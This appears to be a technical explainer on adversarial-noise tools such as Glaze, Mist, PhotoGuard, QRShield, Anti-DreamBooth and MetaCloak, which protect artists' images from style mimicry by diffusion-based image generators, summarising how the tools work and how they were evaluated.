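# Adversarial noise as a protection for artists' images against AI image generators

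## How an image generator learns from an artist's pictures, and where noise can interfere

A protective perturbation is a small, calculated change to an image's pixels. Artists add one to a picture before posting it online so that if an AI image generator later learns from the picture or edits it, the output will be wrong or unusable. The protected image should look nearly the same as the original to a human viewer. The main purpose is to hinder style mimicry, the generation of new images in a particular artist's style. A copier is anyone who uses an artist's images in these ways without consent.

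The technique grew out of older research on fooling image classifiers. Four tools from 2023 brought it to generators:

- Glaze (February) makes a generator that trains on an artist's pictures pick up a different style.
- Anti-DreamBooth (March) spoils generators that someone trains on a few photos of a person, and it also has an effect on artworks.
- Mist (May) combines two kinds of interference so that one protected image can resist several ways of copying.
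- Nightshade (October) corrupts what a new general-purpose generator learns about a word.

Artists could avoid the problem by keeping their work offline, but most find customers online. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people, nearly all artists. Over 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had already begun posting less or taken work down, or expected to.

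### Inside a latent diffusion model

The generator is usually a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and modify, uses this design.

The first component is an image encoder $\mathcal{E}$, which compresses a picture $x$ into a smaller array of numbers called the latent, $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with a few numbers at each. A decoder turns latents back into pixels. Developers train the encoder and decoder together so that a picture passed through both looks almost unchanged. They do this once, and everything else in the generator works on latents.

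Next comes the denoiser, the part that learns what pictures look like. During training, the developer takes a picture with a caption, encodes it, and mixes random noise into the latent:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ is an array of Gaussian noise. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so a small $t$ leaves the latent nearly clean and the largest $t$ leaves almost pure noise. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, a neural network with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption, and predicts the noise. Its training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

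$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is the caption and $\tau$ is a text encoder that turns it into vectors. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce this error. To separate the added noise from the picture underneath, a denoiser must learn what pictures with such captions tend to look like, so it learns about dogs, oil paint, or one illustrator's linework from a simple prediction task. The caption influences the prediction through cross-attention, in which each position in the latent grid draws information from the words most relevant to it.

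To make a new picture, the generator starts from a latent of pure noise. Guided by the user's prompt, the denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, and the program removes part of that noise. These two steps repeat, often dozens of times, and the decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels.

*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes in newer generators. One is the move from the older U-Net denoiser to diffusion transformers, which cut the input into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. The other is flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to picture instead of predicting the noise. Both can still run on latents from an image encoder.

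The denoiser in such a model works on latents rather than pixels, so an artist's changes to a picture affect training only through their effect on its latent. The encoder that produces the latent is partly meant to discard detail that people cannot see, so a barely visible perturbation has to survive this compression to interfere with training. If it survives, it can give the picture a latent that resembles another image's, or one on which the denoiser makes large errors.

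### Three uses of a picture

How much either kind of interference achieves depends on what the copier does with the image.

A company may include an artist's picture in the training data of a base model, the general image generator that others later adapt to a particular artist or subject. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the size of these datasets at 500 million to 5 billion images from the web, with little filtering beyond a check that caption and picture match. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time to train. Because training takes so much computation, developers often continue training an existing model on new data, as *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025) recounts for later Stable Diffusion versions. Once a base model has been trained on enough pictures labelled with an artist's name,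 someone can imitate the artist by using the name in a prompt, without supplying any images. The prompt "a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski" worked because the data included so many of the Polish artist's pictures under his name. Such prompts tend to fail for artists with less work online.

An artist with 1,000 pictures in a training set of 5 billion supplies one image in five million. Perturbing so few images cannot disrupt training as a whole, so a protective perturbation has to change what the model associates with a particular word, despite all the unprotected images labeled with the same word.

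Most of the tools address fine-tuning, in which the copier takes a finished base model and trains it further on a small set of images, such as one artist's work. Shan and colleagues found in the Glaze study that as few as 20 pieces could be enough and that the process took about 18 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Fine-tuning can be done in several ways, which differ in which of the model's numbers they change.

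Full fine-tuning continues the original training on the new pictures and lets all the denoiser's weights move. DreamBooth, which Ruiz, Li and colleagues presented in *DreamBooth* (2022), does this with only three to five images of a subject and ties them to a rare identifier, as in "a [V] dog". Left to itself, such training would make the model forget what other dogs look like. The method therefore adds a second term to the loss:

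$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', c_{\text{pr}})\|_2^2$$

The first term covers the subject's images with their prompt $c$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, covers images that the original model generated from a generic prompt $c_{\text{pr}}$, such as "a dog". Training took about five minutes on a data-centre processor.

LoRA reduces how many numbers a copier has to train. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed it for language models in *LoRA*, and users of image generators adopted it. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 4, the copier trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

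Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new word for an object or style without changing the generator's weights. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, searched for a single new word vector using the ordinary denoising loss on three to five images. The vector can be used in a prompt like any other word, but it can only produce what the unchanged model is already able to draw.

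All four methods feed the artist's pictures through the image encoder. *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) points out that copiers rarely retrain this encoder, probably because the denoiser depends on its latents staying the same, so protective noise has a fixed target there. The denoiser is harder to target. Textual inversion leaves it unchanged, but in the other methods it changes during training, in response to the protected images themselves. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as disrupting a generator that does not yet exist when the defender computes the noise.

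In the remaining use, the picture serves as a reference for an image editor, a generator that takes an existing image and an instruction and returns a changed or new image. This involves no training. The simplest version is image-to-image generation, in which the program encodes the picture, adds a moderate amount of noise to the latent, and denoises it under a new prompt. Other systems pass the reference through an additional image encoder and use the result to guide generation. The survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) lists FastComposer, which handles several subjects this way without fine-tuning. A protection has to work in a single run, on one image, through whatever encoder the editor uses, and other protected pictures by the same artist don't add to its effect.

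A perturbation's success against one use of an image generator is poor evidence that it will work against another. Liang and Wu report that an earlier perturbation worked well against image-to-image generation but failed against textual inversion, although both methods ran on latent diffusion models.

### Computing the noise

The method behind all these tools comes from the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network go wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a change people could hardly see could make a network misclassify an image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data.

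Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain how small changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the products. If every input moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with the number of inputs, and a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. With weights of equal size, its typical effect grows with the square root of $n$, which makes it almost 900 times weaker for this picture. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method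 to work, and a perturbation built this way made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

The limit $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8. A value of 120 must then stay between 112 and 128, while Mist's default budget of 17/255 lets it range from 103 to 137. Some tools instead use a perceptual similarity measure to limit how different the whole picture looks, so budgets from different papers are not always comparable.

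A larger budget strengthens the effect but makes the picture look worse. Van Le and colleagues measured how often a generator trained on photos of a person produced images with no detectable face. The rate was 7% with unprotected photos, 8% at a budget of 0.01 (in the units of their experiment), 63% at 0.05, and 80% at 0.15. As the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.15, the fidelity of the protected photos to the originals fell from 48.7 to 26.0 decibels on a standard scale. Shan reports that artists were less willing to post a protected picture in place of the original at larger budgets.

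To find a good perturbation within the budget, the tools generally rely on some form of gradient-based search. The standard version is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It needs a surrogate model, a generator or encoder that the defender can run and inspect, and a loss that measures how badly that model goes wrong. It then proceeds as follows:

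1. Start from the original picture.
2. Run the current version through the surrogate model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every colour value the direction of change that would raise the loss.
4. Move every value one small step of size $\alpha$ in its direction.
5. Pull any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

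In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back in step 5:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value that starts at 120 and rises every round reaches 128 after four rounds. A fifth round would take it to 130, so the algorithm returns it to 128. Mist runs 100 such rounds with steps of 1/255. If the aim is to bring the image's latent close to that of a chosen target image, each step goes in the direction that reduces the distance between the two latents.

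Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it ended at very similar loss values every time. They took this as a sign that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They tested classifiers of small images, so the finding applies to generators only by analogy. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the procedure as the standard benchmark attack.

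### Who moves first

In the usual adversarial-example experiment, the person computing the noise can study a fixed network, but an artist has to compute it before the copier has chosen a model. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens. The artist adds the perturbation and publishes the protected image. The copier downloads it and only then decides which model to use, how to train it, and whether to process the image first, for instance by blurring it or by adding noise and upscaling. The copier can also try several methods and keep the best result. The artist can upload a new version later, but this doesn't change copies that others have already downloaded or that are stored in a web archive.

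The artist therefore has to guess which model a copier will use. The perturbation fits the surrogate model, and its value depends on transfer, meaning whether it still works on other models. In early 2023 the guess was fairly safe because the large majority of copiers used Stable Diffusion. Shan and colleagues began their Glaze experiments by assuming that artist and copier used the same encoder, then relaxed that assumption later in the study.

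The copier also chooses which pictures to train on, and most working artists have years of unprotected work online. Studies disagree about how much this matters. When Van Le and colleagues trained on four photos of a person, 63% of the generated images had no detectable face if all four photos were protected, 29% if two were, and 8% if one was, about the same as with no protection. In the Glaze study, 87.2% of the artists surveyed rated the protection successful even when only a quarter of the pictures carried it. The first study measured whether faces could be detected, while the second relied on artists' judgment of whether the generator had missed the style. Neither tested a copier who trains only on pictures posted before the tools existed.

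## Noise that misleads the image encoder: Glaze, Mist and PhotoGuard

Glaze aims its noise at the image encoder, the part of a generator that copiers rarely retrain. So do one mode of Mist and one version of PhotoGuard, a tool against malicious photo editing that Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues presented in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). All of them solve nearly the same problem, which Hönig and colleagues write in a general form. For a picture $x$, the tool looks for a change $\delta$ that achieves

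$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x+\delta,\, x) \le p$$

Here $z_{\text{target}}$ is a latent that the defender picks, $d$ measures how different two pictures look, and $p$ is the perturbation budget. The tools differ mainly in their target and in how they measure visible change.

Targeting only the encoder also saves computation, because the gradient doesn't have to pass through repeated runs of the denoiser. *MIRAGE* (2026) gives this as the reason much of the later work on image editing targeted the encoder, although it found the resulting noise ineffective against commercial editors. The encoder also seems more vulnerable than the denoiser. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) found that attacks on latent diffusion models worked mainly through the encoder, while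 the denoiser was hard to disturb.

### How a small change moves a latent

A toy example applies the linear arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues to a single latent value. One position in Stable Diffusion's latent grid corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, which has 192 colour values, three per pixel. Suppose that each colour value is scaled from 0 to 1, and that the latent value is a weighted sum of all 192, with weights of either +0.05 or −0.05.

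At a budget of 8/255, the defender can raise every colour value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lower every one that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the contributions then push the latent value in the same direction:

$$192 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.30$$

If each colour value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

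$$\sqrt{192} \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.02$$

Every pixel has changed by the same amount in both cases, but the calculated change moves the latent value about 14 times as far.

Salman and colleagues compared random noise with encoder noise of the same strength in 60 edits made with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured how closely the edits of altered photos matched the edits of the untouched originals, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Photos with random noise scored 0.75, and photos with encoder noise scored 0.58. Random noise therefore had some effect too, and the gap is smaller than in the toy example, but this scale compares finished pictures, so its scores may not track changes in the latents.

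In a real encoder, unlike the toy one, each latent value depends on a wider area than its own patch, and Stable Diffusion has four latent values at each position, which share the same pixels. Suppose the weights for a second latent value agree in sign with those for the first at 96 of the 192 inputs and disagree at the other 96. The change that raises the first value by 0.30 then leaves the second unchanged, and the defender can raise both by at most 0.15 each. A tool that aims for a particular target has to make compromises like this across all 16,384 latent values of a 512 by 512 picture.

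A real encoder isn't linear either, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found neural networks to be less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. A gradient computed at the original picture soon becomes inaccurate as the picture changes, which is a good reason to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one, as all these tools do. We also can't use the toy to determine whether a given shift is large enough to change what a generator learns, which depends heavily on the target.

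### Glaze: the same picture in another style

The latent has to contain enough information for the decoder to rebuild the picture, including the objects, their positions and their colours as well as the style. Shan and colleagues argued that earlier tools, most of them designed to defeat face recognition, wasted the limited noise they could add when used against generators, because they shifted all of these features at once. An artist only needs to protect the style, so the protection has worked if the copier's model learns to paint the artist's mountains in the wrong style.

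Nobody has a mathematical definition of style, so Glaze gets at it by comparing two versions of the same picture:

1. Glaze chooses a target style. It encodes a few pictures in each candidate style, averages their latents, and measures how far each average lies from the average of the artist's own work. It then picks at random among the styles between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. The experiments used 1,119 candidates, so about 280 would have qualified for any one artist.
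2. Stable Diffusion redraws each of the artist's pictures in the target style, using image-to-image generation and a prompt such as "an oil painting by Van Gogh". The subject and layout stay roughly the same.
3. Glaze searches for noise that moves the original picture's latent towards the latent of the redrawn copy.

Because the two pictures have nearly the same content, most of the difference between their latents comes from style, and the search spends its budget there. The third step minimizes

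$$\|\mathcal{E}(\Omega(x,T)) - \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\, x) - p,\; 0)$$

where $\Omega(x,T)$ is the copy of $x$ in target style $T$. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) estimates how different two pictures look to a person by comparing how a trained neural network responds to them. With $p$ at 0.05, a protected picture that scores 0.04 incurs no penalty, while one that scores 0.07 incurs a penalty of $0.02\,\alpha$. A single pixel can change by more than 8/255 if the overall result still looks close to the original. In the 2023 study, Glaze ran this search for 500 steps per picture, which took 1.2 minutes on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

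A copier who fine-tunes on these pictures usually pairs each one with a caption that ends in the artist's name, such as "mountain range by [name]". Automatic captioning still described the protected pictures correctly, so the model receives an accurate description, the artist's name, and a latent shifted towards the wrong style. Shan and colleagues advise artists to use the same target style for all their work so that every picture shifts the model in the same direction. Even a partial shift of the latents towards the target leads to a blend of two styles, such as thick Van Gogh brushstrokes in a realistic portrait, which may already be useless to the copier.

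To test whether the choice of target mattered, the team adapted three older tools to the same encoder and LPIPS budget. The best was Fawkes, a tool against face recognition, which they aimed at a randomly chosen picture by a different artist. Artists rated its protection successful in 41.0% of cases, compared with more than 93% for Glaze.

### Mist and PhotoGuard: a pattern or a blank image

In the mode that targets the encoder, Mist shifts the latent of every protected picture towards that of one fixed image, rather than disguising one style as another. By default, the fixed image is a dense repeated pattern made from the word "MIST". A generator trained on these pictures tends to produce images covered in unwanted texture.

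Liang and Wu tested four target images on Van Gogh paintings, using DreamBooth for training. They compared 50 generated pictures with the originals using FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which measures how much the overall statistics of two sets of images differ. A higher FID means the imitations are further from the real paintings. They also tested what happens when a copier first crops 64 pixels from every side of the protected pictures and enlarges the rest.

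| Target image | FID | FID after cropping and enlarging |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 274 | 280 |
| Black image | 326 | 308 |
| Photo of a sculpture | 380 | 336 |
| Photo of a building | 498 | 321 |
| Repeated "MIST" pattern | 393 | 354 |

The building photo had by far the largest effect before cropping but lost about four-fifths of it afterward, while the repeated pattern kept more than half. Liang and Wu suggest that high contrast makes a target's effect larger and that repetition helps the effect survive cropping. Four images and one painter are weak evidence for a general rule, and FID is unreliable on as few as 50 pictures, but later work followed up both ideas.

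The black image did worst. Liang and Wu think this is because a blank target gives the model nothing specific to learn in place of the artist's work.

A blank target is better suited to PhotoGuard, which aims to stop people from editing a photo. PhotoGuard's encoder attack moves the photo's latent towards that of a plain grey image, with a budget of 16/255 and 200 steps of projected gradient descent. An editor that starts from this latent lacks much of the information it needs to keep the photo recognizable. In one example, Salman and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion to turn a photo of two men at a tennis match into a wedding photo. The edit of the protected photo looked clearly wrong, but the men still wore wedding suits, because the text prompt reaches the denoiser by a separate route that the noise doesn't affect. A second version of PhotoGuard, which also computes the noise through the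 denoiser, removed the suits too. It needs so much memory that the team could run it through only a few denoising steps.

PhotoGuard was one of the three older tools in the Glaze comparison, and it gave artists little protection there. Shan and colleagues tested a slightly different version, which pushed latents towards zero rather than towards those of a grey image, but the result is consistent with the poor performance of Liang and Wu's black image. Erasing information can spoil an edit of a single picture, but disrupting training requires a target that teaches the model something false.

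Salman and colleagues expected that cropping, rotating or filtering a photo could remove the protection, and Shan later reported that a small amount of Gaussian noise was enough to remove it. Salman and colleagues also did not expect the protective noise to work on future models. To make the protection last, they proposed that AI companies train new models to fail on photos that carry the old noise. This depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models people use for the editing.

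### How artists rated Glaze in 2023

Shan and colleagues thought only people could judge whether an imitation had captured someone's style, so they asked artists. Their main survey had 1,156 participants, and 151 of them took part in a longer follow-up.

Four working artists each supplied between 26 and 34 private pictures, none of which appeared in the public training sets that the team checked. The team added 30 pictures by each of 195 historical painters. For every artist, the team fine-tuned a model on 80% of the pictures and used the captions of the rest to generate new ones. The human ratings covered the four working artists and nine of the historical painters. Each participant saw four generated pictures beside four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The top two ratings counted as success.

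Participants judged the protection successful in 4.6% of ratings when the model had trained on unprotected pictures by the working artists, and in 94.3% when the pictures had been treated with Glaze. For the historical painters, the success rate rose from 4.2% to 93.3%, even though Stable Diffusion had already learned something about their styles before the fine-tuning. The low rates without Glaze show that participants weren't simply approving of everything. Glaze did about as well against Scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained models on uploaded pictures by a method the team didn't know, raising the success rate for working artists from 6.2% to 92.5%.

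All these results are for an LPIPS budget of 0.05. At that level, more than 92% of the artists said they would post the protected picture instead of the original. At 0.2 the noise was plainly visible, but about a third said they would still post it.

A high rating doesn't prove that the noise is still at work, because artists could also rate a bad imitation as a success for the protection. The team also tested DALL·E-mega, an older open model, and artists rated the "protection" successful 31.9% of the time when there was none, because the model's pictures were poor to begin with. Counting these as successes is reasonable if the question is whether the copier can compete with the artist.

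This matters most for the countermeasures that the team tested against their own tool. When the copier added Gaussian noise to the protected pictures or compressed them as JPEG files before training, the protection's success rate stayed above 87.4%. It stayed above 85.3% when the copier then ran a denoising or upscaling program on the generated pictures. In a more demanding attack, the copier retrained the encoder to give protected and original pictures the same latent, then retrained the rest of the generator to match. The imitations moved closer to the artist's real style, but their quality fell so far that the success rate remained above 88.7%. In each test, part of the protection came from the damage that the countermeasure did to the pictures. A copier who could weaken the noise without that damage might do much better, and Hönig and colleagues later found ways to do so. They also found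 that the Glaze team's training script used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the paper reports version 2.1, and that the script produced weak imitations even from unprotected art.

Two other attempts helped the copier little. The first was to generate 100 pictures for each prompt and keep the best. An automatic classifier matched at least one picture to the artist's genre in 4.3% of cases, but these pictures tended to be of lower quality. The second was to detect protected pictures and leave them out of the training set. A detector trained on 20 known originals found fewer than 53% of the protected pictures.

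The team released Glaze in March 2023 and told users that it was not a permanent solution. By June, people had downloaded it more than 740,000 times.

### QRShield: a target designed for the generator

Glaze and Mist use targets that look different to people. In *QRShield*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked which targets do the most damage inside the generator. They kept the encoder objective but built the target directly as a latent instead of encoding a picture.

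Their design follows from three experiments on latent diffusion models with a U-Net denoiser. In the first, they removed different bands of detail from the latents of artworks, added the same noise to each version, and measured how much the denoiser's prediction changed. Removing the finest detail (the high frequencies) changed it most, although those bands carried no more energy than the others. In the second, a repeating target disrupted training more than a non-repeating one. In the third, moving one of the latent's four channels (the grids of values that make it up) towards a pattern moved most of the others in the same direction, so a single pattern for all four is easier to reach than four different ones. This reduces the conflict in the toy example, where latent values that share pixels interfere with each other.

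QRShield therefore starts with a small block whose values are all +1 or −1 and tiles it two by two across the latent grid. It adjusts the block so that mixing the pattern into an artist's latents produces as much fine detail as possible, measured by comparing the mixture with a blurred copy of itself. Each artist gets one pattern for all their pictures. Finally, QRShield runs a gradient-based search through the encoder, much like Mist's, but smooths each gradient and carries over part of the previous step's direction.

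Mo and colleagues tested the method on five contemporary and seven historical artists, with 16 training pictures each, and used Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the main experiments. For each artist, they generated 60 pictures from a model trained on protected work and compared them with pictures from a model trained on the clean originals. The table gives the FID between the two sets, where a higher FID means more disruption.

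| Training method | Glaze | Mist | QRShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 149 | 186 | 307 |
| LoRA with DreamBooth | 175 | 328 | 383 |
| Textual inversion | 179 | 249 | 306 |

QRShield also led on the study's other three measures and beat the other four tools the team tested. It took about 11 seconds and 3 gigabytes of graphics memory per picture, compared with 58 seconds and 16 gigabytes for Mist. The repetition accounts for much of the gain. Without it, the FID under full fine-tuning fell from 307 to 179, slightly below Mist's score. More repetition didn't help, and an eight-by-eight tiling scored only 189.

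The comparison can put Glaze at a disadvantage because all four measures give higher scores to any departure from what a clean model would produce. Glaze aims for a clean picture in the wrong style, but a picture ruined by texture can score higher. No artists rated the results. Mo and colleagues also didn't test a copier who tries to remove the noise first, and they give no number for the perturbation budget, so it's hard to compare the noise's visibility with that in earlier studies.

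Mo and colleagues do report that QRShield transfers between models. They computed noise on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and tested each set on all three versions. Against version 2.1, the FID was 313 for noise computed on version 1.4 and 307 for the other two, so the choice of surrogate model made almost no difference. But QRShield's noise depends only on the surrogate's encoder, and Hönig and colleagues note that versions 1.5 and 2.1 share the same one. The nearly identical scores suggest that version 1.4 has an equivalent encoder too. The test therefore shows that the noise keeps its effect when the denoiser changes, but not whether it does when the copier's model has a different encoder. Mo and colleagues left generators without a U-Net, including those built on diffusion transformers, to future work.

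## Noise that disrupts the denoiser and the fine-tuning process

A tool can look for noise that makes the denoiser fail on a picture, instead of moving the picture's latent towards a target. This is difficult because most kinds of fine-tuning change the denoiser.

### AdvDM: raising the denoiser's error

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, introduced an early tool of this kind, AdvDM. They wanted a protected picture to be one to which the generator assigns a low probability. A diffusion model can't compute that probability directly, so AdvDM works with the training loss, which is an upper bound on the probability's negative logarithm:

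$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the protected picture $x+\delta$. Training lowers this error by changing the weights $\theta$, while AdvDM raises it by changing the pixels. Raising an upper bound doesn't prove that the probability falls, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

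The error depends on the step number $t$ and the Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and nobody can average over every combination. AdvDM therefore draws a new $t$ and $\epsilon$ in each round of projected gradient descent and takes one small step for that draw. Over many rounds, the changes that raise the error for draws in general add up. Liang and colleagues tested this on 100 photos of aeroplanes with a budget of 8/255, using textual inversion to teach the generator the object. The FID was 54 without protection, 123 after 10 rounds, 186 after 40 and 212 after 1,000. The time per photo rose from under 2 seconds to almost 3 minutes, and the team chose 40 rounds. At a budget of 2/255, the FID didn't change.

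It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the denoiser. AdvDM's gradient passes through the image encoder to reach the pixels, so the search can also succeed by moving the image's latent far from its original position. In the same experiment, an attack on the encoder alone reached an FID of 175, close to AdvDM's 186.

The study's evidence for art is mostly visual. The team took 20 paintings by each of 10 artists and showed that generated pictures no longer resembled the artist's style. They again used textual inversion, which doesn't change the denoiser that AdvDM used to compute the noise. In a single test with DreamBooth, on 20 Van Gogh paintings, the protected set produced pictures full of chaotic texture.

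### Why fine-tuning can undo the noise

AdvDM's noise raises the denoiser's error on an artist's pictures, but a copier who fine-tunes the denoiser on those pictures with DreamBooth trains it to reduce the same error. Suppose the noise raises the average error from 0.10 to 0.30. The larger error produces larger corrections to the weights at the start of training. After a thousand steps, the error may be back near 0.10, and the noise may no longer be harmful because AdvDM computed it for the original weights.

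A high error at the start is also the wrong thing to aim for. The artist cares about what the model can draw once training is over. Van Le and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_i L(\theta^*, x_i) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L_{\text{DB}}(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i)$$

In the inner problem, the copier trains on the protected pictures with the DreamBooth loss $L_{\text{DB}}$, which produces weights $\theta^*$. In the outer problem, the defender chooses noise within the allowed budget to make those weights do badly on the clean pictures $x_i$.

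Solving this exactly would mean tracing how each pixel affects the final weights through about a thousand training steps, which takes more memory than most machines have. The tools below approximate the solution.

### Anti-DreamBooth: rehearsing the copier's training

The cheaper of the two approximations that Van Le and colleagues tried fine-tunes one surrogate model on clean photos of the person, freezes it, and computes all the noise against it. The other, which became the standard version of Anti-DreamBooth, alternates between training and attack. It needs a few clean photos of the person as a reference set, and repeats these steps:

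1. Copy the current surrogate model.
2. Fine-tune the copy briefly on the clean reference photos.
3. Use the copy to update the noise, by projected gradient descent, so that its prediction error on the protected photos rises.
4. Throw the copy away, and fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly protected photos.

In the fourth step, the surrogate learns from the protected photos much as the copier's model will, so each update to the noise has to work against a model that has already begun to adapt. Protecting four photos took about 5 minutes on a data-centre processor, compared with 2 minutes using the frozen surrogate.

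The tests used 50 people from each of two face collections. On VGGFace2, 63% of images had no detectable face with the alternating method, as mentioned earlier, compared with 56% with the frozen surrogate. On CelebA-HQ, the frozen surrogate did slightly better, with 34% compared with 31%, while the rate for unprotected photos was 10%. These results support only a modest gain from rehearsal over a surrogate that has already learned the person from clean photos.

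Forty participants also looked at six generated images per person and counted the good ones. The average number of good images fell from 4.72 with clean photos to 0.42 with protected ones, and the average number showing the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16.

Van Le and colleagues worried that noise computed separately for each photo might pull the copier's model in different directions and cancel out. They tried giving all the photos a shared target, which makes encoder noise such as Mist's work, but the rate of missing faces on VGGFace2 was 7%, the same as with no protection. For noise aimed at the denoiser, maximizing the error worked much better.

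The method also depends on guessing the copier's caption. DreamBooth users conventionally call the new subject "sks", a meaningless word. When the copier used "t@t" instead, the share of images with no detectable face fell from 63% to 34%. In *Anti-Diffusion*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues replaced the guessed caption with a text vector that the tool learns from the photos themselves. They also added a loss that pushes the denoiser's cross-attention towards zero, to weaken the link between words and image. In a test with a prompt about a "dslr portrait", 60% of images had no detectable face with their version, compared with 37% or 40% with Anti-DreamBooth, depending on the assumed caption.

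Their comparison also shows that tools that don't simulate the training can do badly. When DreamBooth was trained on VGGFace2 photos, 1% of the generated images had no detectable face with PhotoGuard and 3% with Mist, compared with 10% for unprotected photos. Encoder noise can still work against fine-tuning, though. On paintings, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StyleGuard*, measured an FID (higher means more disruption) of 383 for Mist and 327 for Anti-DreamBooth at the same noise budget, compared with 234 for no protection. DreamBooth doesn't retrain the encoder, so the encoder can't adapt to Mist's noise, and texture that ruins a painting may still leave a face that a detector can find. The evidence that simulating the training gives better protection is strong for portraits but much weaker for art.

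### MetaCloak: many stages of training at once

In *MetaCloak*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) argued that Anti-DreamBooth's surrogate model doesn't accurately simulate the copier's fine-tuning, because it keeps training on clean photos that the copier won't have. They also argued that blurring the pictures slightly removes most of the protection. Hönig and colleagues later included Anti-DreamBooth in their independent tests of such cleaning.

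MetaCloak replaces the single surrogate with a pool of five, each fine-tuned on the clean photos for a different length of time. For a training run of 1,000 steps, these would be 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 steps. In each round, the program copies one of the surrogates and trains the copy for one step on the protected photos, which shows how the current noise is about to change the model. The program then applies a random blur, flip or crop to the photos, measures the copy's prediction error, and adjusts the noise to increase that error. The original surrogate also takes a training step on the protected photos before the next round. After 4,000 rounds, the noise should work on a model at any stage of training and survive the transformations. Protecting each person's photos takes about 3 hours on a graphics processor.

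Liu and colleagues tested Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak at a noise budget of 11/255 against a copier who blurs, flips and crops the photos before training. They report a face detector's average confidence that the generated images contain a face. On VGGFace2, it was 0.90 for clean photos, 0.88 for photos protected with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.43 for those protected with MetaCloak.

Most of that gain came from the random transformations, such as blurs and crops. Adding them to the basic method, without the pool of surrogates, lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.52, while adding only the pool lowered it to 0.79. A defender with little computing time would therefore gain more from the transformations than from the pool.

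### Why the copier's pictures come out damaged

All these tools maximize a prediction error without specifying what the images the copier generates should look like. Those images still reliably come out distorted and covered in texture.

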